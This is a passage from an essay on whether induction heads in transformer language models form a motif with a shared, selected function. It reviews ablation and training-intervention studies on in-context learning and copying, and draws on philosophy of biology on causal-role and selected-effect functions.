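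Such reuse is a problem for the claim that induction heads have a single function. If a head copies from context early in training and later helps retrieve memorised labels, its current effect may not be why it formed. The concept heads in OLMo-2-7B that began as token copiers may be an example of this reuse in a language model.

Literal induction heads seem to last in ordinary language models, since fully trained models such as GPT-2 Medium and Pythia-410M still have strong ones. Ordinary text keeps introducing names and phrases that a model can't have memorised, so copying remains useful however long training continues. In the image experiments, by contrast, the same characters kept their labels throughout.

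The in-context learning score stays near 0.4 nats after the phase change, but induction heads may not remain responsible for it. The loss at the 50th token continues to fall. Olsson and colleagues point out that lowering the loss by the same amount from this better starting point is probably harder, and that other mechanisms may develop to do it. Their argument that induction heads account for most in-context learning is therefore stronger for the phase change than for the end of training.

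## What do induction heads contribute to in-context learning?

The third condition for a motif is that the structure serves the same function wherever it occurs. Researchers have made a narrow claim about induction heads, that they copy from context, and a broad claim, that they drive most in-context learning. The broad claim would include few-shot tasks, where a model works out what to do from a few examples in the prompt.

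The narrow claim has fairly good support. Ablating induction heads made copying worse in several open models, and ablating 32 of them stopped Llama-2-7B from copying nonsense. But other heads copy too. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* describes an experiment in which Bansal and colleagues (2023) removed heads from a model, starting with those with the lowest copying scores. The model's total capacity for copying fell almost linearly from the first removal. The broad claim is harder to test, and the results depend heavily on how researchers measure in-context learning.

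### How strong was the original case?

Olsson and colleagues hypothesized that many heads in large models apply a looser version of the induction rule, in which the earlier pair only has to resemble the current one, and that these heads account for most of the models' in-context learning. They graded their own evidence for two versions of this claim.

| Claim about induction heads | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
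|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The causal evidence comes from more than 50,000 ablations of single heads. For each one, Olsson and colleagues recalculated the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens on 10,000 passages. In small models without MLPs, induction heads accounted for almost all of this difference from the start of the phase change to the end of training. They also found no good alternative explanation in the two-layer model. The only other candidates were heads that copy without matching prefixes, but one-layer models also have these heads and never show the improvement.

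The ablations are harder to interpret in models with MLPs. Some in-context learning may come from attention and MLP layers working together, so the damage from removing a head no longer shows how much that head contributes. Redundant heads make ablating a single head even less informative.

Olsson and colleagues did not ablate heads in their six large models, so their evidence there is that induction heads formed when in-context learning improved, that a few of these heads did more than literal copying, and that the measurements looked similar at every model size. They argued that if the mechanism changed between small and large models, the measurements would probably have shown it.

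They also noted that over 75% of the final loss difference develops during the phase change, and that one might "naively" credit induction heads with that share. The paper's rounded figures of 0.15 and 0.4 nats show only that the share is at least about 60%. Other mechanisms that formed during the phase change may account for part of either percentage.

### Removing heads from larger models

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ablated heads in two larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, and measured few-shot accuracy instead of loss. They removed the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores (about 10 or 31 of Llama's 1,024 heads) by replacing each head's output with its average output on unrelated text. As a control, they removed equal numbers of random heads from the same layers.

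The main tasks used arbitrary patterns that the model could learn only from the prompt. In one, it had to decide whether a string of four letters repeats a pair, as in X H X H. In another, it had to tell pairs such as "grape shark" (a fruit and an animal) from pairs such as "couch soldier" (furniture and a profession). It answered with the meaningless labels "Foo" and "Bar". The table gives Llama's accuracy after ten examples, where random guessing would give 50%.

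| Task | Intact model | 1% induction heads removed | 1% random heads removed | 3% induction heads removed | 3% random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition (X H X H) | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Recursion (V D D D) | 91.5% | 67.9% | 86.5% | 52.9% | 84.6% |
| Centre-embedding (X B V B X) | 80.4% | 53.0% | 74.6% | 50.7% | 71.5% |
| Word pairs | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |

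Other papers usually quote a loss of up to about 32%, which is the drop of 31.6 percentage points on the repetition task after removing 1% of heads. Removing 3% brought accuracy on the letter tasks close to the level of guessing. InternLM2 lost less on repetition, 14.7 points with 1% of heads removed and 15.6 with 3%.

The ablations also made examples less useful in ordinary language tasks. For each task, Crosbie and Shutova calculated how much ten examples improved accuracy over none. When Llama had to judge whether a sentence was subjective, removing 1% of its heads, chosen from the induction heads, reduced this benefit by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% when the heads were chosen at random. On a sentiment task the benefit fell by 113%, meaning the model did worse with examples than without them. In hate-speech detection, however, removing Llama's induction heads did not clearly do more harm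 than removing random ones.

Removing a head also removes anything else it does. To isolate the induction pattern, Crosbie and Shutova kept the heads but blocked only their attention to tokens that had earlier followed a token similar to the current one. On the letter tasks, this usually did nearly as much damage to Llama as removing the heads. On the word pairs, blocking the pattern in 3% of heads lowered the score by 17.2 points, compared with 30.0 for removing them. This suggests that the pattern accounts for a little over half of what these heads contribute to that task. In InternLM2, blocking did more damage than removal, possibly because a blocked head still has to divide all of its attention among the remaining tokens and so copies something irrelevant, while a removed head contributes only a harmless average.

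These effects are large, but in all the arbitrary tasks the right answer is a label that already appears in the prompt. After "mango shark:", a head that finds an earlier fruit-animal pair can copy the label that followed it. Crosbie and Shutova left out examples that shared a word with the query, so an exact match was not enough, but the last step was still copying. Their results therefore support a version of the narrow claim that allows looser matching. They acknowledge that such experiments can't show whether other mechanisms also matter.

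### Heads that carry the task

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, by Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt, tested one such mechanism. In 2023, two groups of researchers found that a model's activity on a few-shot prompt contains a compact representation of the task, called a function vector. Adding this vector to the model's activity can make the model perform the task without useful examples. The heads that produce the vector are called function-vector heads.

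To find them, Yin and Steinhardt used a test devised by Todd and colleagues. They took prompts such as "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" and recorded each head's average output. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, which hides the task, and inserted one head's average output into the model as it read the shuffled prompt. The head's score is

function-vector score = P(right answer with the output inserted) − P(right answer without it),

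averaged over many prompts and tasks.

They compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% for both induction and function-vector scores. In the other five, the two top groups overlapped by 5% to 15%. The scores are still related, because the top heads on one typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other.

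This overlap affects the ablation results. When Yin and Steinhardt removed heads by induction score alone, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they removed random heads, as Crosbie and Shutova had found. But when they repeated the experiment and kept the top 2% of function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters did about as little damage as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still did a lot of damage, even when they kept the top induction heads. The gap between the two types grew with model size; in the 70-million-parameter model, they mattered about equally.

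The comparison is probably somewhat biased towards function-vector heads, because researchers select these heads for their effect on few-shot answers but select induction heads for where they attend in random text. Yin and Steinhardt scored heads on 26 tasks and tested the ablations on 19 others, but a head that helps with one set of few-shot tasks is likely to help with another. Sparing the heads that score highly on both measures also attributes their whole effect to the function-vector mechanism, when some of it may come from induction.

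The training results suggest a different role for induction heads. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, while function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000 and strengthened gradually until the end. Many heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which then declined, but no function-vector head became an induction head. Few-shot accuracy started to rise at about the time induction heads appeared and kept rising long afterwards.

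Yin and Steinhardt offer two possible explanations. One is that induction is a stepping stone that some heads stop using once they learn something more effective. This doesn't explain the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. The other is that the heads that seem to change do both jobs all along, and their induction scores fall only because their attention becomes more varied. If so, heads that only carry function vectors should matter less, but removing them did substantial damage. They suggest removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop.

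### Training a model without rewarding copying

Şahin and colleagues did something close to this with a model of one billion parameters. They called their method HAPAX, after *hapax legomenon*, a word that occurs only once in a text. It ignores the loss at position j whenever the last two tokens have already occurred together, that is, whenever there is an earlier position i with

xᵢ₋₁ = xⱼ₋₁ and xᵢ = xⱼ.

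In "Dr Lee met Ana. Dr Lee thanked Ana again", only the second "Lee" meets this condition. The model still reads that token, but its prediction of the token doesn't count toward the training loss. The researchers trained an ordinary model and a HAPAX model from the same starting weights on the same 41.7 billion tokens of the Pile. The rule masked 13.2 billion of those tokens (31.7%) in the HAPAX model's loss.

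This greatly reduced copying. At step 5,000, the ordinary model correctly continued a repeated sequence of random tokens 93.7% of the time, and the HAPAX model only 13.3%. A third model, for which the researchers ignored the same number of randomly chosen tokens, scored 93.5%, so the loss of training signal can't explain the drop. They did not train this control beyond step 5,000. At the end of the main runs, step 19,900, the HAPAX model's accuracy was 66% below the ordinary model's, so it had regained some ability to copy.

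In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80%, most of them in a burst early in training. In the HAPAX model, only one did, and it developed gradually over about 1,800 steps. Many of the HAPAX heads that still matched prefixes did not copy. Six of the ten with the highest prefix-matching scores lowered the probability of the right token, compared with two in the ordinary model.

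HAPAX removes the reward for copying and also penalizes copying. It masks from the loss every position where the correct next token also followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. At the remaining positions, copying such a token is always wrong, so the model can lower its loss by learning to avoid copying. This probably explains why so many of its prefix-matching heads suppress the token they attend to.

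The researchers then tested both models on 34 abstractive tasks, such as naming a country's capital or giving a verb's past tense, where copying is not supposed to provide the answer. Each prompt had five examples. Some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples anyway. The researchers therefore repeated the test using only examples whose answers differed from the right one.

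| Type of task | Ordinary model | HAPAX model | Ordinary model, right answer excluded | HAPAX model, right answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and word length (8 tasks) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Tense, plurals, synonyms, antonyms (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Facts and sequences (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Word translation (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
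| Sentences (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
| All 34 tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

On average, the HAPAX model did about as well as the ordinary one in the first test and better in the second. When the researchers excluded the right answer from the examples, the two models differed by a statistically significant amount on 28 tasks, and the HAPAX model did better on 26 of them.

However, the second test exaggerates the HAPAX model's advantage. On a sentiment task, the ordinary model's accuracy fell from 64.6% to 2.7% when the right label was excluded from the examples, because copying a label from them was then always wrong. The HAPAX model's accuracy rose from 17.4% to 36.8%, presumably because it had learned not to repeat what it had just seen. Neither test is quite neutral, since copying helps on the first and hurts on the second.

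The 12 tasks on translation and word forms give a fairer comparison because excluding the right answer made almost no difference to them. The HAPAX model averaged 17.3% on these tasks, compared with 13.0% for the ordinary model. Both models did better on most tasks with five examples than with one, so they were using the examples. The HAPAX model still developed function-vector heads and concept heads, and its function-vector heads contributed causally to these tasks.

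The HAPAX model did much worse than the ordinary model when the answer had to come from the prompt. When asked to pick the first of three listed items, it was right 19.1% of the time, compared with 94.9% for the ordinary model. This is the clearest evidence that copying and abstractive learning are separate abilities, because the same change in training greatly impaired copying and left abstractive learning largely intact.

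One strong prefix-matching head remained even though nothing rewarded it. To find out how, the researchers recorded the output of layer 4 in the ordinary model at step 5,000, when it had previous-token heads but no strong prefix-matching heads. They inserted this output into an untrained copy of the same network. The highest prefix-matching score in the untrained layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The three heads that scored highest after the insertion were also among the top five in the ordinary model at the end of training.

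Random starting weights seem to make certain heads slightly prone to match prefixes as soon as they receive information about previous tokens. Previous-token heads may form for other reasons, such as joining the pieces of split words. The effect is small, with 0.122 far below the 0.8 that the strong heads reached, but it is relevant to why induction heads form.

The main results come from one run of each model. Two more seeds gave similar patterns, though they were run on different hardware and with different numerical precision. A larger model with 2.8 billion parameters also gave similar patterns. Accuracy was low on many tasks (Polish to English was about 2% for both models), so the experiment provides little evidence about abilities that appear only in larger models or with longer training.

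### What the loss difference measures

These results explain much of the disagreement with the original case, because the loss difference used there turns out to respond mainly to copying. Olsson and colleagues chose that measure because it covers every use of the context and doesn't depend on which tasks researchers pick. They expected it to correlate with few-shot performance on average, and noted that it can't isolate particular abilities.

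A rough calculation shows why. Let q(t) be the share of tokens at position t that complete a repeated pair, and let g be the average amount by which copying lowers the loss on them. Copying then adds about

g · [q(500) − q(50)]

to the loss difference. If q rises from 10% at the 50th token to 25% at the 500th, and g is 2 nats, copying adds 0.3 nats. That would be most of the 0.4 that Olsson and colleagues observed. These values are only illustrative, but repeated pairs do become more common as a text gets longer. In contrast, ordinary text seldom contains a list of words with their translations, so a model could become much better at such lists with almost no effect on its average loss.

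HAPAX gives a sense of how large g can be. At step 5,000, the validation loss was 2.67 for the ordinary model, 2.70 for the randomly masked one and 3.76 for HAPAX. If the whole gap between HAPAX and the ordinary model came from the 31.7% of tokens that complete repeated pairs, HAPAX's loss on those tokens was about 3.4 nats higher on average. It would then typically have given the right token about one thirtieth of the probability that the ordinary model did.

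During training, the loss difference improved abruptly in the ordinary model and got worse in the HAPAX model, although the two did about equally well on abstractive tasks. When the researchers recalculated it using only passages where neither the 50th nor the 500th token completed a repeated pair, the ordinary model's abrupt improvement disappeared and the two models were statistically indistinguishable. This restricted measure is also biased, because copying is always wrong on the tokens it keeps. The added loss from the ordinary model's mistaken copies could therefore hide some real improvement.

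Yin and Steinhardt found the same split by ablation. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected the loss difference more than removing function-vector heads did, the opposite of the result for few-shot accuracy. This gap narrowed as models grew. In the smallest models, removing either type had no more effect than removing random heads, which is hard to reconcile with the strong effects that Olsson and colleagues reported in small models. The methods differ, though, since Olsson and colleagues removed one head at a time and held attention patterns fixed.

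The original results already showed signs that the measure misses a lot. The score hardly differed between the smallest and largest models with more than one layer, though the largest surely makes better use of a prompt. Olsson and colleagues found that large models gain most of their advantage over small ones within the first ten tokens, so a measure that starts at the 50th token can't register it.

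They also found that ablating most other heads increased the score. They attribute this to copying, which can make up for weaker ordinary prediction when the text repeats itself. Removing a head that helps with grammar raises the loss everywhere, but less on later tokens because the model can copy more of them. The difference between early and late loss grows, so the damaged model appears to have learned more from its context.

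### Training with extra copying

*Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, by Mohammed Sabry and Anya Belz, studied the question by giving models extra practice at copying. Their method, Bi-Induct, inserts snippets into ordinary training text. Each snippet is 20 random tokens, a space, and the same 20 tokens again. At the start of training, a snippet preceded half of the text passages, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end. Other models received snippets with the second half reversed, or a mixture of both kinds. The researchers trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, and used the same amount of computation for every variant at each size.

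The snippets reliably increased induction activity, but few-shot performance hardly changed. The table shows average scores on 14 standard benchmarks.

| Parameters | Ordinary text only | Closest or best variant with snippets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | 22.7 | 22.5 (reversed copies) |
| 0.5 billion | 23.6 | 23.9 (forward copies) |
| 1 billion | 24.2 | 24.3 (mixture) |

On a second set of 19 simple tasks, such as choosing an item from a list or capitalising a word, the best one-billion-parameter model was the one trained only on ordinary text. The extra practice might have been expected to help, since some of these tasks can be solved by copying.

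Sabry and Belz found a possible reason by removing the top 2% of induction heads in each layer. This hurt few-shot performance more than removing random heads did, and the relative loss was greatest in the models trained only on ordinary text. The snippets seem to have spread induction over more heads without making the model depend on it more, so strong induction scores are a poor guide to how much a model relies on induction.

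Backward copying hardly developed. Models trained on reversed snippets had scores near zero for attending to the token *before* an earlier match, which backward copying requires. Training on a pattern was evidently not enough to produce heads for it. The reversed snippets disappeared by the end of training, and ordinary text gives little reason to copy backwards.

Bi-Induct is weak evidence against the broad claim. The ordinary models already had induction heads, so extra ones may have been unnecessary. Models of this size also do poorly on many standard benchmarks, which leaves little room for differences to show. HAPAX is the stronger test because it removes most of the copying instead of adding to it.

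### What is left of the broad claim?

Defenders of the broad claim can still argue that it was about the loss difference, meaning how much better a model predicts later tokens than earlier ones. The claim holds up reasonably well on that measure, because copying accounts for a large part of the difference in ordinary text and induction heads do much of the copying. It is weaker for few-shot learning, which is what most researchers now mean by in-context learning.

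They can also point out that the original hypothesis included looser kinds of matching. HAPAX masks only exact repeats, so a model could still benefit from matching "National" at the start of a line with the same word after a space, which is a different token. Şahin and colleagues therefore trained a stricter version that also masked pairs of similar tokens. Its accuracy on the abstractive tasks was only 10.9%, or 12.8% with the right answer excluded, well below the ordinary model's 20.6% and 15.1%. We would expect this drop if looser induction contributes to abstractive learning. But the stricter rule masked 52.5% of all tokens, many of them unrelated to copying, so the loss of training signal could also explain the drop. The researchers did not train an ordinary model with 52.5% of its tokens masked at random, which would help to separate the two explanations.

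A third defence is that induction heads may help other mechanisms develop, even if the finished model no longer needs them. This is consistent with the Pythia models, where some heads changed from induction heads to function vector heads. HAPAX shows that a one-billion-parameter model doesn't need a burst of strong induction heads for abstractive learning. But induction heads may still speed up the process in ordinary training, or the few that remained in HAPAX may have been enough.

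For the third condition, the shared function is therefore copying from context, though the matching is sometimes approximate. Induction heads contribute to few-shot tasks when the answer, or its label, is in the prompt. On other few-shot tasks, they seem to contribute about as much as function-vector heads in the smallest Pythia model, but little more than random heads in models above a billion parameters. This contribution varies too much with model size to be the function that all induction heads share.

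## Does their function explain why they exist?

Even if every induction head copies from context, copying might not be why models have these heads. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound, but only the pumping seems to explain why animals have hearts. The fourth condition for a motif requires copying to explain why induction heads exist in the same way. Philosophers have two main accounts of function, and induction heads satisfy one much more easily than the other.

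### Two accounts of function

In 1975, the philosopher Robert Cummins argued in *Functional Analysis* that functions explain what a system can do. On this account, a part's causal-role function is what it contributes to whichever capacity of the whole system researchers choose to explain. When a model predicts the surname "Okonjo" after a repeated "Professor", the previous-token head's causal-role function is to record that "Professor" came before "Okonjo" earlier in the text, and the induction head's is to find that record and copy the surname.

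The other account starts from Larry Wright's 1973 article "Functions", which proposed that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. *"Why" Functions* (1987), a dissertation in the same tradition, requires that the effect be a consequence of the item's presence and that having the effect be causally relevant to the item's presence. In biology, natural selection usually supplies the causal link. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood and so helped animals survive and reproduce. An effect that meets both conditions is a selected-effect function. Godfrey-Smith's *Functions* (1993) describes much of the later debate as a refinement of Wright's idea.

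The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* describes a long-standing concern about whether talk of functions assumes that nature has purposes. Neither account of function needs that assumption, so both can apply to a trained network without implying that anyone intended it to have induction heads.

There is good evidence that copying is the causal-role function of induction heads, but this is partly true by definition, because Olsson and colleagues classified heads as induction heads only if they copied. However, heads that copy random tokens also help to copy names and labels in meaningful prompts, which does not follow from the definition.

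Causal-role functions are also easy to find because, as Cummins pointed out, any effect of a part contributes to some activity of the whole. Heart sounds, for instance, keep the circulatory system from being entirely quiet. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* agrees with him that functional analysis mainly aims to explain a system's capacities rather than the presence of its parts, though it proposes adding a constraint based on causal history. The fourth condition is about why a part is present, so it requires a selected-effect function.

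### Does gradient descent select?

Natural selection works on a population whose members vary and reproduce, whereas gradient descent adjusts the weights of a single network. If selection requires rival variants, it seems nothing in a trained network can have a selected-effect function.

Cummins's objection to selected-effect explanations in biology suggests a way round this. His example was the contractile vacuole, which pumps excess water out of single-celled freshwater organisms. Some marine species have the same structure, although they face the opposite problem. He concluded that the processes that put the vacuole there do not depend on what it does. Mutation changes an organism's genetic plan, and the organism builds whatever the plan specifies, useful or not. In his words, "natural selection cannot alter a plan, but it can trim the set". The argument is open to dispute even in biology,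 because selection over many generations affects which plans later mutations have to work with. But it has much less force for neural networks, because gradient descent does alter the plan, according to the plan's effects.

To see how, let w be one weight in an induction circuit. Divide the training loss into L_copy, from the tokens that copying could predict, and L_rest, from all the others. If we measure training time so that the learning rate is 1, and ignore refinements such as momentum, the weight at time T is

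w(T) = w(0) − ∫₀ᵀ (∂L_copy/∂w) dt − ∫₀ᵀ (∂L_rest/∂w) dt.

The three terms are the weight's random starting value, the total change due to tokens that copying could predict, and the total change due to everything else. Suppose a weight grows from 0.01 to 1, and the second term contributes 0.95 and the third 0.04. Copying then accounts for about 96% of the weight's growth. If the same is true of most of the circuit's weights, the circuit exists largely because it lowered the loss by copying.

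This process meets both conditions for a selected-effect function, even though there are no rival networks. *"Why" Functions* presents selection among options as one way an effect can be causally relevant to an item's presence, so it allows for others. Someone who reserves the word "selection" for populations could call the process reinforcement instead without changing the explanation of why the heads exist.

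Heads within a single network also vary somewhat. When Şahin and colleagues gave an untrained model information about previous tokens, the heads that matched best were also among the best after ordinary training. This is a little like selection among variants, except that the heads that are not selected remain in the network and can develop other functions.

Unlike a designer, gradient descent responds only to immediate improvements, so it can't reinforce a half-formed induction circuit for copying that the circuit will only do later. In the simplified transformer that Muşat and colleagues analysed, the output part of the circuit first grew because predicting an average of the context was better than predicting nothing. That part's original selected effect was therefore cruder than induction. Biologists call a trait an exaptation if it now serves a use other than the one it evolved for, as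 with feathers that first kept animals warm and later helped them fly. Parts of the induction circuit may have a similar history, although the change happens within one short stretch of training.

A selected-effect function can also explain why a structure was kept. Many training runs use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. At a decay rate of λ, a weight that nothing else acts on halves every (ln 2)/λ units of time. A circuit that no longer lowered the loss would therefore tend to fade, so one that stays strong through a long run probably still helps. But a circuit could easily remain if training ended soon after it stopped helping.

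### Removing the reward for copying

In the masking experiments, Şahin and colleagues removed most of the formula's copying term but kept the starting weights and the rest of the text. Wang and Murfet did much the same in a smaller model. Hardly any strong induction heads formed in either case, so most such heads seem to depend on having lowered the loss by copying.

The subtraction is not exact, because removing one term changes the course of training, which changes the last term too. In Şahin and colleagues' masked model, the remaining loss also penalised copying, which may account for part of the drop. Aoyama and colleagues' artificial texts partly avoid this problem, because every token counted towards the loss. Induction heads still didn't form when repeats were too unreliable for copying to help much.

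The models in *Copy-Paste Language Models* provide weaker evidence. They formed fewer induction heads when another component could do the copying, as a selected-effect explanation would predict. But they also became better at predicting tokens for which that component was almost switched off, so adding the component evidently changed more about training than the need for induction heads.

Training may have selected the prefix matching that survived masking for an effect other than copying. Most of the strongest prefix-matching heads in the masked model suppressed the token they attended to, which would have reduced the remaining loss. Training may therefore explain their attention pattern just as much as it explains that of ordinary induction heads.

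Some matching may instead be a by-product. Two of the three strongest prefix-matching heads in the trained masked model also improved at matching when the researchers put previous-token information into the untrained network. The two networks had the same starting weights, which suggests that some of the leftover matching came from those weights. This evidence is stronger because it comes from untrained layers, where no reward could have acted, but the matching there was very weak. Chance and previous-token information can apparently produce a slight tendency to match, which training turns into a strong head if copying is rewarded.

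The two heads in the circuit may also exist for different reasons, because previous-token heads have other possible uses, such as joining the pieces of split words. Copying seems to be a large part of why previous-token heads form in Wang and Murfet's small model. In larger models, though, it seems safer to claim a selected-effect function for the induction head than for the whole circuit.

### Objections to motifs in biology

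Biologists have had a similar argument about whether the structures they find are adaptations. In 1979, Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin compared some traits to the spandrels of St Mark's Basilica in Venice, the curved triangular spaces that form where a dome rests on rounded arches. The spaces are a by-product of the arches, but the mosaics fit them so well that a visitor might think the builders made the spaces for the mosaics. Gould and Lewontin accused many biologists of making the same mistake by inventing a plausible use for each trait and treating that as the reason it evolved.

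The philosopher Daniel Dennett replied in 1995 that the builders could have filled those corners in other ways, so the shape they chose still needs an explanation. A spandrel can also be useful. Ruth Millikan, a leading defender of selected-effect functions, says that biologically useful spandrels have causal-role functions. The objection therefore shows why the usefulness of induction heads isn't enough to explain their existence, but it doesn't show that they are by-products. The weak matching in untrained layers is a good candidate for a spandrel, but the strong heads aren't, because they mostly disappear when copying no longer helps, whereas a spandrel would remain as long as the structure that produced it did.

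Ricard Solé and Sergi Valverde applied the idea to network motifs in 2006. Gene networks grow partly by duplication, in which a copied gene starts with the original's connections and later loses or changes some. Solé and Valverde argued that this growth can make certain patterns common even if selection never favours what the patterns do. The best reply for feed-forward loops is that their regulators are mostly unrelated, so duplication can't have produced most of them. The equivalent worry about transformers is that their architecture and training method produce induction heads whatever the text. Researchers can test this more directly than biologists can, by keeping the architecture and training method the same and changing only which predictions count towards the training loss.

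In 2007, Michael Lynch argued that mutation, recombination and genetic drift (random changes in how common a gene is) can build complicated gene networks without selection for their structure. He thought biologists should rule out these processes before calling a structure an adaptation. One reply is that a functional explanation can predict details that a neutral one doesn't. In the arabinose system, for example, the delay was about as long as the stray pulses it would need to filter out. In neural networks, random starting weights and the random order of training examples act somewhat like drift. They influence which heads do the copying, but strong induction heads form across many seeds when copying helps, and rarely form when it doesn't.

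Ingram, Stumpf and Stark object that one pattern of connections can have several functions, depending on the strengths and timing of its links. A biologist can reply by specifying more than the wiring, such as whether a feed-forward loop has an AND gate or an OR gate. Researchers who study transformers can do this by defining an induction head as one that copies as well as matches. That excludes the suppressing heads in the masked model, but it also makes it less informative to say that induction heads copy. Researchers then have to explain why matching and copying occur together so often. The drop in loss from copying can explain this, since matching alone lowers the loss very little.

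### Starting from the job instead of the structure

Studies of motifs usually start with a common structure and look for something it does well. In 2009, Ma, Trusina and colleagues started with a function instead, and asked which small enzyme networks can adapt. A network adapts if its output responds to a change in a signal and then returns close to its earlier level even though the signal stays changed. They examined all 16,038 three-enzyme networks that connect the input to the output, each with 10,000 parameter settings.

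Only 395 of the networks, about 2.5%, could adapt reliably. All of them contained either a type of negative feedback loop or a feed-forward loop whose two paths have opposite effects. This is stronger evidence than a count of existing circuits, because it shows what the alternatives were and that nearly all of them fail. If a cell needs to adapt using only three enzymes, that function explains much of the circuit's structure.

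The same kind of exercise is possible for induction on a much smaller scale. Suppose an earlier head can write either the previous token or the position of an earlier copy of the current token. A later head can use that information in its queries, keys or values, and its only other inputs are tokens and positions. This gives six circuits, and the table shows what each would do at the second A in A B … A.

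| Earlier head writes | Used in the queries | Used in the keys | Used in the values |
|---|---|---|---|
| The previous token | Can't tell which position followed A | Finds B and copies it | Finds the earlier A and copies what came before it |
| The position of an earlier copy | Moves one position on and copies B | Finds tokens that were themselves repeats | Copies a position instead of a token |

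Of the six circuits, only the canonical circuit and pointer arithmetic work. Pointer arithmetic also needs positional information in the residual stream, so only the canonical circuit works in a model without it. In such a model, the function and the architecture together would explain the circuit's structure almost completely.

The exercise leaves out circuits with three or more heads, MLP layers and less tidy heads, all of which real models have. Muşat and colleagues came closer to a full search, because their proof covered every way training could change the weights of their simplified transformer. A search on the scale of the enzyme study would have to cover many small transformers and test how reliably each can copy. It would show which circuits can copy, but researchers would still need training experiments to find out whether a particular model has such a circuit because it copies.

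### When copying goes wrong

Language models sometimes get stuck repeating a phrase. Induction heads could plausibly make this worse, because each repetition adds another match to the context. If m earlier positions match with a score of s and the other n − m positions score zero, the share of attention on the matches is

m · e^s / (m · e^s + n − m).

With a score of 5 in a text of 1,000 tokens, the share rises as follows.

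| Number of matches | Attention on the matches |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13% |
| 2 | 23% |
| 5 | 43% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 20 | 75% |

If the same token followed every match, the head increases its support for that token with each repetition. This calculation covers one idealised head, and other parts of a model can weaken or strengthen the loop. Şahin and colleagues found less copying in text generated by their masked model, but masking changed much more than the model's induction heads.

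*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* looked for a way to reduce repetition without losing useful copying. The researchers collected 1,000 texts in which a model had started to repeat itself. They compared each MLP neuron's activity in the 30 tokens before the repetition began with its activity in the 30 tokens after, and called the neurons with the largest increases "repetition neurons".

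They then ablated neurons and heads in Llama-3.1-8B while it sorted strings and word pairs into "pattern" and "non-pattern", with ten examples in the prompt. Removing one induction head made little difference. Removing three or more reduced the share of letter patterns that the model labelled correctly by about 76%, and the share of word patterns by 53% to 63%. For the letter tasks, removing three heads improved accuracy on the non-patterns, so part of the effect may be that the model became less likely to answer "pattern". Removing more heads also garbled the output.

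Removing repetition neurons in the last layers reduced correct labelling of patterns by up to 60%. Removing those in the middle layers made generated text less repetitive and only modestly reduced performance on the pattern tasks. The researchers suggest that induction heads detect a pattern and then activate repetition neurons, which encourage the model to repeat it. If so, it may be possible to reduce harmful repetition by intervening downstream of the induction heads, without changing the heads themselves.

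Whether a head that sustains a loop is malfunctioning depends on which account of function we use. Selected-effect accounts clearly allow for malfunction, because a thing keeps the function that explains its presence even when it can't perform it. Millikan, in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, stressed that devices can't always perform their proper functions, her term for functions that come from a thing's history. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood. By this standard, an induction head malfunctions if its attention spreads too thinly over a long text to copy a name.

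When a model gets stuck repeating itself, its induction heads still do what training rewarded, which is to find an earlier match and copy what followed. The conditions are unusual, however, because the context now consists largely of the model's own output instead of text that people wrote. Harmful repetition is therefore better described as a failure of the whole model than as a malfunction of its induction heads.

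Causal-role accounts also let us say that the head's function is to copy even when copying does harm. Cummins argued that if flying stopped helping pigeons to survive, enabling flight would still be a function of their wings. But nothing in his account favours helpful capacities. If we wanted to explain why models get stuck repeating themselves, we could equally say that an induction head's function is to keep the repetition going. To call the repetition a failure, we need a standard from outside the analysis, such as what users want or what training rewarded.

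### Which level of detail does the function explain?

Copying might explain why a model has a certain kind of mechanism without explaining every detail of it. The philosophers Arnon Levy and William Bechtel defended this sort of explanation in *Abstraction and the Organization of Mechanisms* (2013), arguing that leaving out what the parts are made of can improve an explanation when the behaviour depends mainly on how the parts are connected. They used network motifs as an example. A feed-forward loop delays a response because of how its parts are connected and how it combines its inputs, whatever the proteins are.

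Similarly, the description "link each token to the one before it, then find the link and copy" fits transformers, models with smeared keys and probably Mamba. The reward for copying explains this organisation fairly well. It explains less about why transformers use a separate attention head to make the link, because that depends on the architecture. More abstract descriptions therefore cover more models but explain less about induction heads in particular.

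*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) treats induction heads as an example of content-general computation, in which a system applies the same operation whatever its inputs mean. This is relevant to selection because training rewarded models for copying particular names and phrases, but not for copying most of the random sequences on which researchers test them. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible ordered pairs, far too many to learn one at a time. If a circuit ignores the identity of the tokens, every repeated pair can improve the same weights, which may be why training on particular cases produces a general rule.

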